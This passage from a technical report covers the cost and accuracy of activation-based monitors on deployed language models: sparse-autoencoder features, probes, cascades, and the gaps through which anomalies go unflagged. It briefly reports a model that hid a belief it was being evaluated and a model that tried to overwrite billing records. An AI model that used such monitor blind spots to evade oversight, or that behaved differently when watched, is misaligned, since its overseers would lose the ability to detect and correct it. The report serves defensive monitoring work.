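An encoder with 65,536 features compares each 4,096-number activation with every feature, which takes about 268 million multiplications per token. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, so an autoencoder at one layer adds about 3 percent to the computation. A Mahalanobis distance adds only 0.2 percent. The number of multiplications in the encoder grows with the number of features. The largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained had 34 million features, and an encoder of that size would need about 17 times as many multiplications as the model itself.

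Running the autoencoder only after an alarm cuts its compute by a factor of 100 if 1 percent of requests raise one. The investigator then needs the activations for those requests. At two bytes per number, storing one layer's activations takes about 8 kilobytes per token, or 164 terabytes a day for a million requests of 20,000 tokens. It's cheaper to keep the text and rerun the model on the 10,000 flagged requests. But waiting for an alarm misses any anomaly that doesn't show up in the total score.

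An operator could also compute a short list of features on all traffic. For 1,758 features, this takes about 7 million multiplications per token, fewer than the Mahalanobis distance takes. It requires an autoencoder that doesn't fix the number of active features, because with a fixed number, whether one feature is active depends on the others. Tillman and Mossing's autoencoder fixed the number at 64, so after training they replaced that rule with a threshold that lets each feature be computed separately.

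A monitor can slow a service even when it needs little computation. Alfano and colleagues' classifier has only about 350,000 parameters. When it shared the model's processors and 64 people were using the service, it reduced output by 4.8 percent and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds, because users had to wait for the scores. Moving it to its own processor cut the loss of output to 0.6 percent. Khatri's library can run a monitor inline, where it can stop a reply before the next token, or in the background, where it adds no delay but can't intervene in time. Finding the responsible features can usually wait, so it should run in the background.

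### What companies have deployed

*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, written by the vendor, Goodfire, describes the clearest published case of SAE features in a commercial product. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to find personal information in messages to its AI agents and filter it out before further processing. Goodfire runs a second, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the one that answers users. An SAE converts the smaller model's layer 12 activations into 32,768 features, and a classifier uses them to label each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.

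This is a trained classifier, not an anomaly detector. Its training data were entirely synthetic, since Rakuten didn't want to train on customers' personal information. Goodfire reports an F1 score of 96 percent. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of flagged cases that are real. The same Llama model scored 51 percent when prompted to do the task in words. Larger models did about as well as the classifier but cost 10 to 500 times as much.

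The SAE classifier handled the change from synthetic to real messages better than classifiers on raw activations did. But a much smaller language model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task did as well at finding exact matches and better at finding partial ones. Goodfire argues that its approach allows new categories to be added later with few extra resources. It also describes the features used by the classifier as very interpretable, but it gives no results on this and leaves attribution to future work.

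The second model processes the message separately, so its activations wouldn't reveal an unusual process inside the model that writes the reply. That doesn't matter for personal information, but it would for the law firm.

Tillman and Mossing's comparison helps put Rakuten's choice in context. They tested three kinds of classifier on harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. The first used raw activations at the last token, and the second used the 1,000 SAE features that differed most between the two classes. For the third, called prompted probing, they added a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and trained a classifier on the activation that followed.

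Prompted probing needed the fewest labelled examples, but it requires running the model again for each check. With plenty of examples, SAE features did about as well as prompted probing on most tasks without the extra run, and generally better than raw activations. But in two of four tests on unfamiliar data, such as training on English and testing on other languages, they did worse than raw activations that were similarly accurate on familiar data. Goodfire found the opposite and suggests several reasons for the difference, including its smaller dictionary and the large share of Japanese text. An operator therefore can't assume that SAE features will be more reliable than raw activations when traffic changes. For harassment, with the most training data, 10 features worked nearly as well as 1,000, which is encouraging for explanation because a reviewer could read 10 names.

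Laboratories' own monitoring systems mostly start with classifiers on raw activations. These classifiers are attractive partly because they add little computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used them to match the performance of a separate classifier 2 percent of the monitored model's size, with almost no overhead. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed cascades that start with such classifiers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer sequence for the company's internal traffic, in which activation classifiers are followed by a model that reviews the case, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and finally a human response.

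No laboratory seems to have published a production monitor that identifies for reviewers the features responsible for an alarm. The closest substitute is showing where in the text a flag occurs. In one of Alfano and colleagues' examples, a user presented the destruction of a company's billing records as routine housekeeping. The classifier did not flag the opening request to list what was there, but it flagged the request to overwrite the data and the model's attempt to comply. Among 2,828 harmful sessions, the first flag fell within the first harmful passage in 56 percent, after it in 28 percent and before it in 10 percent. The remaining 6 percent were never flagged.

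For each token of a text, Weng and colleagues' research tool shows the most active safety features, with a description of each and a score for how good the description is. But it ranks the features by how strongly they activate, not by how much each contributed to an alarm.

### Are feature descriptions accurate enough for triage?

To calculate the description score, Weng and colleagues gave a language model only a feature's description and asked it to predict where in a text the feature would be active. Three other models had written the descriptions. The correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 0.33 for the best writer's descriptions and 0.19 for the worst's. At a correlation of 0.33, the predictions account for about a tenth of the variation in activity. Some of the shortfall may come from the model making the predictions, but a reviewer shouldn't expect a description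 to predict precisely when a feature is active.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to describe a feature from its direction, without examples of text that activates it. The best version agreed with existing descriptions for 52 to 56 percent of features sampled from the whole dictionary, and for about 80 percent of a group of features that the dictionary's training had favoured. This agreement is not the same as accuracy, because the existing descriptions were themselves guesses from examples, and the researchers had kept only the better ones for this test.

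These figures are good enough for sorting alarms but not for dismissing them. If the instruction feature were wrongly described as "legal boilerplate", a reviewer who trusted the description would clear the contract. The feature's position is easier to check, because a reviewer sent to clause 14 will find the instruction there even if the description is wrong. Showing the flagged passage beside earlier passages that activated the same feature would also help the reviewer notice a bad description.

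A newer method describes the whole activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn an activation into a written description and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention it. A paragraph of plain text would be easier to review than 66 feature names. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so a description could probably leave out a small but important anomaly, such as the instruction, with little effect on the reconstruction.

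### Using confirmed anomalies

Once investigators have confirmed a few anomalies of the same kind, the operator can train a classifier to find more. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* tested this on spam and dishonesty. With only 1 to 10 positive examples, adding thousands of negative examples worked better on average than using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Having a language model write variations on the positive examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, although too many variations made the classifier worse.

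Live traffic suits this approach because a day's review might yield nine confirmed anomalies and thousands of dismissed alarms. The dismissed alarms are particularly useful as negative examples because they help train the classifier to recognize harmless kinds of unusual input.
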